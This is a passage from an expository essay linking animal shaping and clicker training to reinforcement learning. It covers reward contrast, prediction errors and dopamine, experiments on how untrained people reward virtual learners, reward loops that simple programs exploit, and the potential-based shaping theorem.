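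Cimarelli and colleagues found only one earlier study of giving dogs food after only some clicks, an unpublished thesis by Wennmacher. Its two dogs already knew the behaviour, so it comes closer than the later study to thinning rewards after mastery. The dogs performed less often and less accurately in sessions where only half of the clicks led to food, and they showed signs of stress. In both studies, though, the trainer still clicked when leaving out the food, whereas a trainer who thins rewards in the usual way leaves out both.

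### When the same food is worth less

Leo Crespi showed in 1942 that the effect of a reward depends on what the animal has had before. Crespi trained rats to run down a runway for between 1 and 256 tiny pieces of food, then switched them to 16. Rats used to larger amounts slowed down until they ran more slowly than rats that had always had 16. Rats used to smaller amounts sped up until they ran faster than the rats that had always had 16. Crespi called these the depression effect and the elation effect, and psychologists now call them negative and positive contrast.

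The depression effect was much easier to reproduce than elation. Most of the experimenters who found elation had given their rats some earlier experience of the large reward. *The effect of chlorpromazine on the depression effect* calls the depression effect one of the most reliable phenomena in rat psychology, and reports that it appeared even in rats given a tranquilliser. This is some evidence against the effect being simply emotional distress.

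Contrast is less dependable in other animals. Riemer, Ellis and colleagues (2016), in *A reappraisal of successive negative contrast in two populations of domestic dogs*, tested 24 pet dogs and 21 dogs in rescue kennels with a method that had produced negative contrast in an earlier study by Bentosela and colleagues, but did not find it in either group. In *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality*, 18 dogs searched for food on boards. After the food got worse, they switched between boards more often than when it had been poor all along, but they ate just as many pieces. They may have been looking for the better food without having lost motivation. *Animal affect, welfare and the Bayesian brain* cites failures to find contrast in zebrafish and chickens. These failures may be due to the methods or to differences between species.

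One piece of sausage therefore won't necessarily make a dog less willing to work for biscuits, but the risk is still worth watching for by trainers, especially after a long run of better food.

### The reward prediction error

Learning algorithms express the role of expectation in a formula. The reward prediction error is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

Here *s* is the situation the learner was in and *s*′ is the one it has moved to. *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the total rewards the learner expects from each of them onwards, and *r* is the reward it has just received. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth now. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than the learner expected. It then corrects its expectation by part of the error:

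*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + αδ,

where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a dog gets a treat worth 10 each time it lies on its mat, and the exercise ends there, so *V*(*s*′) is zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, each treat halves the remaining error.

| Treat | Expected beforehand | Error | Expected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | +10 | 5 |
| 2nd | 5 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3rd | 7.5 | +2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4th | 8.75 | +1.25 | 9.38 |

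By the tenth treat, the error is only 0.02. The food is the same, but the dog has almost nothing left to learn from it. If the trainer gives a jackpot of five treats, the error is about +40 and the dog's expectation jumps to about 30. The next ordinary treat produces an error of about −20.

A marker changes when the prediction error occurs. Suppose a dog knows that a click always means a treat worth 10, but earns a click on only half its attempts. Before each outcome, it expects 5. If we ignore discounting, a click produces an error of 0 + 10 − 5 = +5, silence produces −5, and the treat after the click produces 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, so the dog now learns at the click instead of at the treat. The error at the click is only +1 if the dog succeeds nine times in ten, but +8 if it succeeds twice in ten. Raising the criterion therefore makes each click more informative, provided the dog still earns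 enough clicks to keep trying.

This simple rule doesn't explain two results from animal experiments. A rat that goes from 256 pieces to 16 should lower its expectation towards 16 and stop there, but Crespi's rats ran more slowly than those that had always had 16. The rule also predicts that when food stops, a dog fed one time in four will give up sooner than one fed every time, because it starts with a lower expectation, but animals fed only some of the time often persist longer. They seem to learn something about the pattern of rewards as well as the average.

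### Does dopamine carry the error?

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that some brain cells signal this error by releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger. They drew on recordings from monkeys that received drops of juice, which showed three responses that match the formula. At first, the cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the cells fired at that signal and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal level at the moment the juice was due.

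These recordings could not show that dopamine causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested this with rats that had learned to expect sugar after one signal. When a second signal is added and the sugar stays the same, rats normally learn little about the new signal, because the sugar no longer surprises them. When the researchers used light to activate dopamine cells as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second signal, so the artificial burst of dopamine apparently had the same effect as a surprise.

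*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that researchers generally agree that prediction errors drive learning, but there is much dispute over how the brain computes them. Some researchers reject the prediction-error account of dopamine altogether. Their main alternative is the ANCCR model, in which an animal that receives a reward looks back for events that preceded rewards more often than chance would explain. In this model, dopamine signals that an event may be a cause worth learning about.

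*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* supports this alternative with experiments on mice. In standard models, an animal updates its expectations once per trial, so more pairings of a signal and a reward in the same period should produce more learning. The mice instead learned from each reward in proportion to the time between rewards. When rewards come ten times as far apart, the animal learns ten times as much from each one, so the total learned in an hour stays the same. This does not necessarily mean that dog trainers should give fewer treats, because the mice were learning that a signal predicts a reward, whereas a dog in a shaping session also has to find better movements, which takes many attempts.

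To separate the two accounts, Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a signal and its reward by giving extra rewards, either without warning or after a different signal. The looking-back model, ANCCR, seemed to predict equal weakening, since in both cases more rewards arrived without the original signal. The unannounced rewards weakened the link more, as a prediction-error account predicts. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR by arguing that animals may treat two signals for the same reward as alike. Rewards after the second signal would then partly protect the link with the first. The objection is reasonable, but it adds an assumption that needs its own test.

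Surprise may also change how much attention an animal pays to a cue. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which applies these theories to behavioural therapy for autism, contrasts two possibilities. If animals attend more to cues that reliably predict reward, rewarding every success should help them learn something new about the same cue later. If they attend more to cues whose outcome is still uncertain, rewarding every success should slow that later learning.

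### A baseline subtracted twice

A programmer can build a learner that computes prediction errors without settling any of this. Such a learner already compares a fixed treat with its own expectations. In the simulated mat exercise, the dog's expectation rose from 1.5 to 7.2, so the error for lying down, which always earned 10, fell from +8.5 to +2.8. These errors equal the advantages of lying down at the two stages, and the trainer doesn't have to calculate them or change the treat.

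Now suppose the trainer switches to giving the advantage as the reward. In the later stage, lying down earns 2.8, but the dog still expects 7.2, so the error is −4.4. The error is negative even though lying down is the best thing the dog can do, because the trainer and the dog have each subtracted the dog's average from the reward. A simple learner will recover from this, because its expectation will fall to the new average reward, which is zero.

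The longer-lasting problem is that a learner can come to expect progress. In the next example, the learner expects each day's reward to match the previous day's. One trainer rewards the quality of the learner's work, and the other rewards only improvement on the previous day.

| Day | Quality | Paid for quality | Error | Paid for improvement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | – | 1 | – |
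| 2 | 5 | 5 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When a learner is rewarded for quality, every day of progress brings a positive prediction error. Steady progress brings none if the reward is for improvement, because the learner would have to improve faster than it did the day before to get more reward than it expects.

Raising the criterion is still useful because a clicker trainer usually gives the same reward for every success. If any sit over five seconds earns one treat, a dog that always sits that long has a prediction error of zero whether it sits for six seconds or twenty, so it has no reason to sit longer. With a higher criterion, only some of its sits earn food, and the dog can learn which ones are better. The learner's expectations remove the need to adjust the size of the treat, but the trainer still has to choose which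 responses earn it.

### The trainer's surprise

Another hypothesis is that the size of a reward depends on how surprised the trainer is. The rider who leaps off a young horse may be reacting to a manoeuvre he did not expect that day, even if the owner has practised it with the horse all week.

Pryor's advice to give jackpots for breakthroughs fits this hypothesis, but it doesn't show how trainers actually decide how much reward to give. The jackpot experiments can't test the hypothesis, because the researchers or their equipment controlled when the animal got the large reward. People also tend to give a machine less feedback as it improves, perhaps because they are less surprised, compare it with its own recent performance, or are getting bored.

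A better test would show two groups of trainers the same dog and its record of recent sits, but tell one group that most dogs progress quickly and the other that most progress slowly. If trainers give larger rewards for more surprising improvement, the second group should give more for the same improvement. If they judge only against the dog's own record, both groups should give the same.

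## How people without training experience reward a machine learner

Professional animal trainers learn to judge an animal against its own recent behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports an experiment on whether people do the same without instruction. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to train a virtual dog. Wang (2020), one of the researchers, later described the set-up in more detail in a doctoral thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*.

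### An experiment with a virtual dog

The dog started on the second square of the bottom row of a grid with two rows and five columns. It had to reach a yellow square at the right end of that row as fast as possible without stepping on the two green squares in between. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares and arrived in three steps. A "good" dog went up to the top row, along it and back down, which took five steps. An "alright" dog also avoided the green squares but took seven steps because it began with a needless step to the left.

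The researchers told each participant that earlier training had made their dog bad, alright or good, and showed them examples. The participant then watched the dog make three trips and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. Labels along the slider ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" in the middle.

On the first two trips, the dog behaved as its label suggested. On the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever ratings it had received. All the participants therefore saw the same step to the left at the start of the third trip, but it followed worse behaviour for some, the same behaviour for others and better behaviour for the rest. Wang adds that the researchers assigned people to these groups at random.

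| Group | First two trips | Third trip | Mean rating of the step left | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Declining | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The improving group's ratings of the step were significantly above zero (*p* < 0.05), while those of the steady group (*p* < 0.01) and the declining group (*p* < 0.05) were significantly below it. The improving group differed significantly from each of the others, even after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the steady and declining groups did not differ significantly from each other. If people had judged the step only on its merits, the three groups should have given similar ratings.

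Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the group sizes. The means, standard deviations and test results are roughly what 15 to 20 people per group would produce. That is a small sample, but the 28-point gap between the improving and steady groups is large, at more than one standard deviation.

### Better than before, or better than expected?

Most of the improving group praised the step to the left, although it was never part of the best route and a trainer who compared each step only with the target would have criticised it every time. Some must have disagreed strongly, since the mean of 9.8 is well below the median of 24, but the result is still a problem for any program that treats a rating as a fixed measure of an action's quality.

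The researchers proposed the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current policy, as a model of such feedback, but the ratings only partly fit it. If a dog always steps left, stepping left is exactly as good as its current policy, so the advantage is zero. A trainer who followed the advantage would therefore praise the improving dog, ignore the steady one and criticise the declining one. The participants also criticised the steady dog, at least as harshly as the declining one.

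Wang illustrates policy-dependent feedback with two students who both get a B. A student who usually gets Cs is very happy, while one who usually gets top marks may feel bad. The participants' ratings fit the first student better than the second. One reason may be that the declining dog got worse by much less than the improving dog got better. Suppose a dog loses one point for each step and another ten for each green square. It then loses 23 points on the bad route, 7 on the alright route and 5 on the good route, so the improving dog gained 16 points and the declining dog lost only two. This could explain why participants criticised the declining dog only mildly, but not why they criticised the steady one.

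People may have criticised the steady dog because it seemed to be ignoring them. They had already rated the same step to the left twice, and the dog repeated it even if they had criticised it. The improving dog stopped walking on the green squares after two trips on which people had probably scolded it for doing so. They may have given it some of their praise because it seemed to be listening.

The labels create a further difficulty. A person who had heard that their dog was bad, and had then watched it behave badly twice, could be pleased with the third trip because the dog did better than before or because it did better than its label had led them to expect. The names given to the groups reflect both possibilities. The preprint of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* called them "bad", "alright" and "good", after the labels, while the published paper called them improving,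 steady and degrading. Telling people that a dog is good and then showing them two bad trips could separate the two explanations. A participant who compares the dog with its recent record should then praise the step to the left, and one who compares it with the label should criticise it.

The experiment also differs from shaping. Each participant saw only one version of events, so nobody could reward the step while it was an improvement and withhold the reward once it was routine. The dog's route did not depend on the ratings, so participants could not find out whether raising the criterion would have improved it. They judged behaviour relative to something other than the target, as a shaper must, but the experiment did not test whether they would have raised the criterion.

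### Praise and encouragement

In the virtual-dog experiment, two of the three groups gave mostly negative ratings to the step to the left, but people can be much more generous. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could train her only by dragging the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one. They trained her for as long as they thought necessary and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task she could then do alone. All but one participant succeeded in teaching her the task.

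On average, 69.8% of a participant's messages were positive. Most participants already gave more positive than negative messages in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly. This is evidence against the researchers' initial suspicion that the messages were mostly positive because she improved and so earned more praise.

Trainers who rewarded each action by its advantage would balance praise with criticism, because a learner's advantages average zero. They could still send 70% positive messages if the negative ones were much stronger, but a participant who keeps sending approval to a robot that is wandering around a kitchen is probably not comparing each action with the robot's average.

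Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or people may give up on criticism because it seems to have no effect. The robot, Sophie, did not react visibly to a negative message, so a participant could easily conclude that it had ignored the message. The researchers planned to have Sophie undo its last action after criticism, for instance by putting down an object it had just picked up.

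Both explanations have some evidence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people had a separate button for motivating the learner. People with this button used the ordinary feedback less for encouragement, which suggests that some of the earlier praise was not meant to judge the last action.

The second explanation fits the training data that Li and colleagues collected from museum visitors who taught a program to play a Mario game. Their analysis used 107,395 positive and 99,702 negative key presses, so only 52% were positive. The program could change its behaviour soon after a key press, and people may keep criticising a learner that visibly responds. But the two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the figure for Sophie is an average across people, while the one for Mario pools all the key presses, so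 people who pressed more often count for more. Mario can also fall into pits and run into monsters, which may simply have given people more to criticise.

### Rewarding what the learner should do next

Praise can also refer to future actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines feedback as information about past actions and guidance as information about future ones. Thomaz and colleagues told their participants that the messages were feedback, but many used them as guidance.

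Participants could click on a particular object before sending a message about it, which helped the researchers detect when a message was a suggestion rather than feedback. Feedback should have concerned the object Sophie had just used, but for eight people, fewer than half of these messages did. Stronger evidence came from times when Sophie faced the shelf and the bowl or tray was still there, empty. She had done nothing with it that deserved a reward, so praise for the object made sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such praise.

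Many people sent fewer messages about particular objects as training went on. In interviews, they said these messages did not seem to work. They were right, because the program treated the messages like any other reward. Because people used rewards in this way, Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to suggest the next action in the companion study.

A dog trainer can suggest the next action by moving a treat in front of the dog's nose, and give the treat only when the dog has followed. The participants had only the reward signal, both for suggesting an action and for rewarding one. A researcher who examines only the rewards may therefore mistake a suggestion for praise of a poor action, and conclude that the person was rewarding an approximation of the desired behavior.

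### Why feedback tapers off

If people reward improvement, they should give less feedback as the learner runs out of ways to improve, just as the advantage of lying down shrank in the simulated mat exercise. Human feedback often does taper off. Li and colleagues' analysis included 498 museum visitors who trained Mario for up to 15 minutes. The number of moments at which they gave feedback rose early in training and then fell sharply. Cederborg and colleagues cite a study by Isbell and colleagues in which people training Cobot, a program in a text-based virtual world, stopped rewarding it once it appeared to have learned its task.

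But trainers also get tired, as *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* acknowledges, and fatigue would produce the same decline. In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, Knox and colleagues made a program behave worse whenever its trainer gave feedback less often, and the trainers responded with more feedback. They evidently had some energy left, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation.

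However, the experiment doesn't show that the trainers were comparing the program with its past performance. A person who always criticises mistakes and seldom comments on anything else will also say less as a learner improves and more as it gets worse, even if their feedback on any given action never changes. The virtual-dog experiment is stronger evidence for policy-dependent feedback because it compared ratings of a single action.

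Motivation also affects how much feedback people give. In earlier research by Li and colleagues, trainers gave more feedback when they could see how their program ranked against other people's. In the museum, visitors who could see the scores of their family or friends also seemed to give more feedback early in training, but the difference was not significant.

Sophie's trainers gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to taper off. The average over the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action, and by the third quarter many participants were giving about one. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Sophie's progress was hard to see at first because it often showed only when she restarted the task after a failure.

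How training ended may also explain part of the difference. Sophie's trainers could stop when they thought she had learned the task, so their feedback had little time to decline after she had learned it. Mario's trainers had 15 minutes, and he could learn to run to the right early in the session, which left more time for their feedback to decline.

Animal trainers usually thin rewards gradually and on purpose, but a novice who stops pressing the button could cause extinction in a program that learns as an animal does. The program that the museum visitors trained was protected from this because it learned only when they gave feedback.

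### What silence means

As feedback tapers off, a program has to interpret more silence. Silence in a clicker session means that the dog's attempt did not earn food. When an untrained person says nothing, the action may have been wrong or fine, or the person may have been looking elsewhere.

The learner's best guess about what silence means depends on the trainer's habits. Suppose a trainer praises nine out of ten correct actions but criticises only two out of ten wrong ones. Silence then follows 10% of correct actions and 80% of wrong ones. If the learner is right half the time, the probability that an action met with silence was wrong is 80 / (80 + 10), or 89%. If the trainer instead criticised most mistakes and seldom praised, an action met with silence would probably be correct.

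Loftin and colleagues built a program that can learn how often its trainer gives each kind of feedback and draw conclusions when the trainer gives none. According to Li and colleagues, it learned faster than programs that treat feedback as a numerical reward.

Cederborg and colleagues studied silence by showing 26 volunteers recordings of the video game Pac-Man. The recording paused after each move so that the volunteers could press one key for a correct action or another for a bad one. They had plenty of time to respond, but stayed silent after about 30% of moves. The researchers then gave the evaluations to a program learning the game and measured its average score over 1,000 games.

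The program did better when it treated silence as approval than when it treated silence as disapproval, even when the evaluations came from people who had just been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the recorded moves were mostly sensible, and the program also did better when the researchers marked every move as good than when they marked every move as bad. Approval was therefore a useful default whatever the volunteers had meant by their silence.

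Telling people how the program would interpret silence also affected the quality of their evaluations. On one of the two boards, the program averaged 413 points with evaluations from people who had received no instructions about silence, 410 with those from people told that silence would count as disapproval, and only 371 with those from people told that it would count as approval. The last group was instructed to press the "correct" key only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, so they may have withheld praise that would have helped.

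The researchers also tested a simulated teacher that knew one strategy that always won. It approved moves that matched this strategy and criticised others. The program averaged 372 points with this teacher, 413 with the people who had no special instructions, and 354 with no teacher. The simulated teacher sometimes criticised good moves because they belonged to a different winning strategy, and the researchers think people did better because they accepted several ways to win. This tolerance is useful in shaping, where the learner's next improvement may not be the one the trainer had in mind. The recordings gave no opportunity to test whether people would also accept a poor attempt because it was better than the last one.

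### Reward as a message

Giving less reward over time, or no feedback at all, is easier to understand if people use reward mainly to tell the learner what to do. A trainer who uses reward as an incentive for each correct action should expect the learner to stop when the rewards stop, but one who is explaining what to do has no reason to repeat the message once the learner has understood it.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people use rewards and punishments to reinforce behavior or to communicate. They illustrate the difference with a two-year-old who gets candy for using the toilet. The child might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be the right thing to do because the candy came from its parents. The child behaves the same way in both cases, so you can't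 tell from a single action which lesson the parents intended.

A sequence of actions can show whether people treat rewards as messages or as payment. Suppose an owner wants a dog, Fido, to walk along a path to the house and gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido understands the biscuits as messages, he will go into the house. If he only wants as many biscuits as possible, he can walk back and forth on the path forever. An owner who thinks of the biscuits as payment should notice this and change what earns them, for example by rewarding Fido only when he gets inside.

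Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments. In one, people gave feedback on individual actions by virtual dogs. In another, they trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over time. In the last, they taught programs that learned from their feedback. Some of these programs treated feedback as reward to collect, and others treated it as a message about the correct action. Across the experiments, people strongly tended to use feedback as a message.

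The researchers describe the learner who interprets such messages with a formula. In a slightly simplified form, it is

*P*(π\* | *h*) ∝ *P*(π\*) × ∏ *P*(*f*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, π\*).

Here π\* is a policy that the trainer might be trying to teach, and *h* is everything that has happened so far. *P*(π\*) is the probability the learner assigned to that policy at the start. The learner multiplies this by the probability that a trainer teaching that policy would have given each piece of feedback *f*ᵢ for the action *a*ᵢ in the situation *s*ᵢ. If the owner praises a step towards the house, for example, policies that involve going to the house become more likely.

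The learner's own policy does not appear in the formula. In the simplest version, the trainer rewards an action that matches the target and punishes one that doesn't. Such a trainer would have punished the virtual dog's step to the left in all three groups, because the best route never included it. The improving group mostly praised it, so they cannot have meant simply that the step was correct. They may have meant something more like "warmer", which children call out when a player gets nearer to a hidden object. That is still communication, but a learner can interpret it only by taking its own earlier behaviour into account.

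A learner that ignores this can lose the message altogether. In Cederborg and colleagues' study, the program combined the evaluations of each action by subtracting the number of negative ones from the number of positive ones. If *d* is the difference, the program estimated the probability that the action was good as

0.7*ᵈ* / (0.7*ᵈ* + 0.3*ᵈ*).

The 0.7 means people are assumed to be right 70% of the time. After one positive evaluation the probability is 70%, and after two it is 84%. But suppose a person shaping the program's behaviour approves an action twice while it is an improvement, then disapproves of it twice after the program has learned something better. The difference between approvals and disapprovals is then zero, so the probability returns to 50%, as if the person had never commented on the action.

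### Do novices raise their standards?

Some of the museum visitors became more demanding as training went on. It was easy to teach Mario to run to the right, which is how he finishes a level and earns most of his points. Li and colleagues observed that after a while people started to teach him more complicated things, such as picking up mushrooms. This required him to stop and sometimes go left, so people had to undo part of what they had taught him. The program's scores rose early in training and fell later, and the researchers attribute the fall to these new demands.

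The visitors raised their ambitions without being told to, but this is only loosely related to shaping. Picking up a mushroom is a separate behaviour that conflicts with running right, rather than a closer approximation to it, and it earned no points in the game. An experienced trainer might have taught mushroom collecting separately, or temporarily accepted slower running while Mario learned it, in line with Pryor's law about relaxing old requirements. The evidence is also informal, because the researchers inferred people's aims from watching them.

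The experiments with the virtual dog, Sophie, Mario and Pac-Man had no comparison group of professional animal trainers, so they can't show how differently experts would have taught. The preprint of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* argues that traditional learning programs have largely failed to benefit from expert animal trainers' strategies. It takes three such strategies from behaviour analysis: giving less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it, matching the size of feedback to the size of the change, and rewarding a mediocre action only until the learner has something better. Novices' tapering resembles the first strategy, although it may not be deliberate. The virtual-dog experiment gives partial evidence that novices use the other two, since participants gave more praise after an improvement but no extra criticism after a decline.

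If people's standards rise during training, they should also rate the same behaviour lower later in a long series of ratings. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for this change in ratings from 50 people who had watched programs learn three video games. Each person rated a program continuously from −1 to 1, for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen suspected that people would reward exploration at first and penalise it later, once they expected the program to head for its goal.

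Ji and Chen used an image-recognition model to compare short clips of the programs' behaviour, then plotted the clips so that similar ones were close together and coloured each by its rating. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings, especially in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen take this as support for shifting standards, but the colours show only how high each rating was, not when the person gave it. A rising standard would produce this pattern, but so would a falling standard, inattention or slow reactions. Plotting the ratings of similar clips against time would test for shifting standards more directly.

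Ji and Chen compared only ratings that a person gave within the same five seconds, because the person's standard had probably not changed much in that time. Each five-second window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher rating counts as better, but clips whose ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale count as equal. A model trained on these comparisons then rewards the program in the person's place.

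When the original feedback was good, programs learned better from this model than from one trained to predict the ratings themselves. Combining the models of many people made the results more reliable, and in the more complex games the combined models even beat rewards that experts had designed. These results are indirect evidence that ratings are easier to compare when they are close together in time. They don't show that people's standards rose, because comparing pairs would also help if ratings drifted up and down for no reason.

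The method treats a changing standard as an error to remove. That makes sense when the aim is a single model of what people want, since the model should not learn that exploration is both good and bad. For an animal trainer, though, changing the standard is part of teaching. A person who praises exploration in the first minute and criticises it in the ninth may be telling the learner that it is ready to do better, and comparisons within five seconds cannot convey that.

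## How a reward for progress can be exploited

A learner that treats feedback as a quantity to collect may find ways to collect it without improving. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a dog named Fido earns a biscuit for each step towards the house. If a step away earns nothing and the session ends when he goes in, Fido can earn three biscuits by walking straight inside from three steps away. If he paces back and forth instead, he earns one on every second step for as long as his owner keeps giving them out.

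Pacing is only worthwhile if Fido cares enough about later biscuits. With a discount factor of γ, a biscuit *n* steps from now is worth γⁿ of a biscuit today. When he is one step from the door, going in earns 1. Stepping back and forward for ever earns

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²),

which is more than 1 whenever γ is above about 0.62. At γ = 0.9 it comes to 4.7, so Fido's best plan is to walk up to the door and pace in front of it. His owner could offer a bigger prize for going in, but it would have to be nearly four extra biscuits at γ = 0.9 and nearly 49 at γ = 0.99.

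A positive reward cycle is a loop of behaviour that collects net reward on every pass without reaching the goal. The best-known case involves a simulated bicycle. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes a program that learned from punishment alone how to steer and lean to keep its balance. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) added the harder task of riding to a particular place while balancing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts that when the program received extra reward for progress towards the goal, it rode in circles and collected that reward repeatedly. A circle takes the bicycle both towards the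 goal and away from it, so circling yields net reward only if the reward for approaching exceeds any penalty for retreating.

### Loops in the feedback of real people

The bicycle's reward was a formula that its designers could correct, but people who give feedback by hand create the same kind of loop without noticing. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The yard had nine tiles, and each participant rated every step between them on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at +0.5.

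The researchers then added up the ratings along a six-step loop. The dog takes three steps along the path, two into and through the garden, and one back out to where it started. An owner who praised every correct step and scolded every wrong one would praise four of these steps, including the one out of the garden, and scold two. If praise is worth +0.5 and a scolding −0.5, the loop totals 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1. The participants' ratings totaled +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 participants gave the loop a positive total. They evidently didn't think the scoldings would deter the dog, since 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

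In their later article, Ho and colleagues identify a group of 16 participants who tended to praise any step onto the path, even one away from the house. A dog trained by one of them could earn praise on every step of its pacing, twice as often as Fido in the first example. Another 80 people did the same task with different labels on the scale. Half saw physical labels, from a shock to a biscuit, and half saw verbal ones, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. The type of label made almost no difference. At least one profitable loop was produced by 36 of the 40 people who saw physical labels and 35 of the 40 who saw verbal ones.

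A loop earns less reward as trainers give less praise. In another experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over several days and then, after two days of perfect performance, to walk the six-step loop on the last day. The loop earned an average total of +0.67, and 24 people gave it a positive total. Another 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop, and their average was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. They still praised the correct steps, though less than before, so other loops may still have earned a positive total.

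None of these dogs could exploit the loops, because the researchers had fixed their behaviour in advance. The final experiments used programs that learned. In the first, 180 people each trained one of six kinds of program for ten simulated days. Two kinds treated feedback as a message, and the other four treated it as reward to collect. All six learned to stay on the path about equally well, but only the first two consistently went into the house, while the others walked about on the path collecting praise.

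The participants had good reason to stop this, because the instructions tied a bonus payment to how well the dog did by itself afterwards. Yet there was no sign that they praised the reward-collecting programs any less. Programs that planned ahead, and so exploited praise most efficiently, received slightly more of it than those that learned by habit. A simulated owner that punished walking backwards and entering the garden, and gave a large reward for going into the house, successfully taught all six kinds of program. The problem was therefore the pattern of feedback, not the programs' ability to learn the task.

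### A bonus that cancels around every loop

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to reward progress without creating loops. The designer gives every state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential, for how promising it is. Whenever the learner moves from *s* to a new state *s*′, it receives the task's ordinary reward plus the bonus

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Without discounting (γ = 1), the bonus is simply the change in score. Around a loop of three states, the changes add up to

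[Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + [Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + [Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₃)] = 0.

When the reward is the change in score, the rewards around any loop add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. If Fido's score is minus his distance from the door, a step toward the door earns him 1 point and a step away loses him 1. If he starts three steps away, he will earn a total of 3 points by the time he goes in, whichever route he takes.

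Discounting makes this less obvious. At γ = 0.9, stepping back from one step away to two earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8, and stepping forward again earns 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = +1.1. These add up to 0.3, but the gain comes after the loss and is discounted, so a round of pacing is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19 at the start. An endless series of rounds is worth 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1, the same as going straight in, which earns 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1. Since pacing has no advantage, any ordinary reward inside the house is enough to make Fido go in. As Bahrpeyma points out, a loop can still earn bonuses under this method, but the learner can't raise its total by looping.

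The general proof works in the same way. Over *T* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(*s*ᴛ) − Φ(*s*₀),

where *s*₀ is the first state and *s*ᴛ the last. If the task never ends and the scores are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing, and every policy is left with the same −Φ(*s*₀). Adding the same amount to every policy's total can't change which one is best. This is the potential-based shaping theorem: a bonus of this form leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The theorem also has a converse. Among bonuses that depend only on the state, the action and the next state, no other form is safe for every possible task, apart from simply rescaling the task's reward. Other bonuses may still be safe in a particular task.

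If the task ends, the last state should have a score of zero. Otherwise its score stays in the total as an extra prize or penalty for finishing there. The original theorem also requires fixed scores, but Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that a designer may revise them during training. The bonus must then add a state's score at the time the learner arrives and subtract that same score when the learner leaves, even if the score has since changed.

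An owner who praises progress but ignores backsliding can't meet these conditions with any set of scores. Suppose the step from *s*₁ to *s*₂ earns 1 and the step back earns nothing. Without discounting, Φ(*s*₂) would have to be 1 higher than Φ(*s*₁) and also equal to it.

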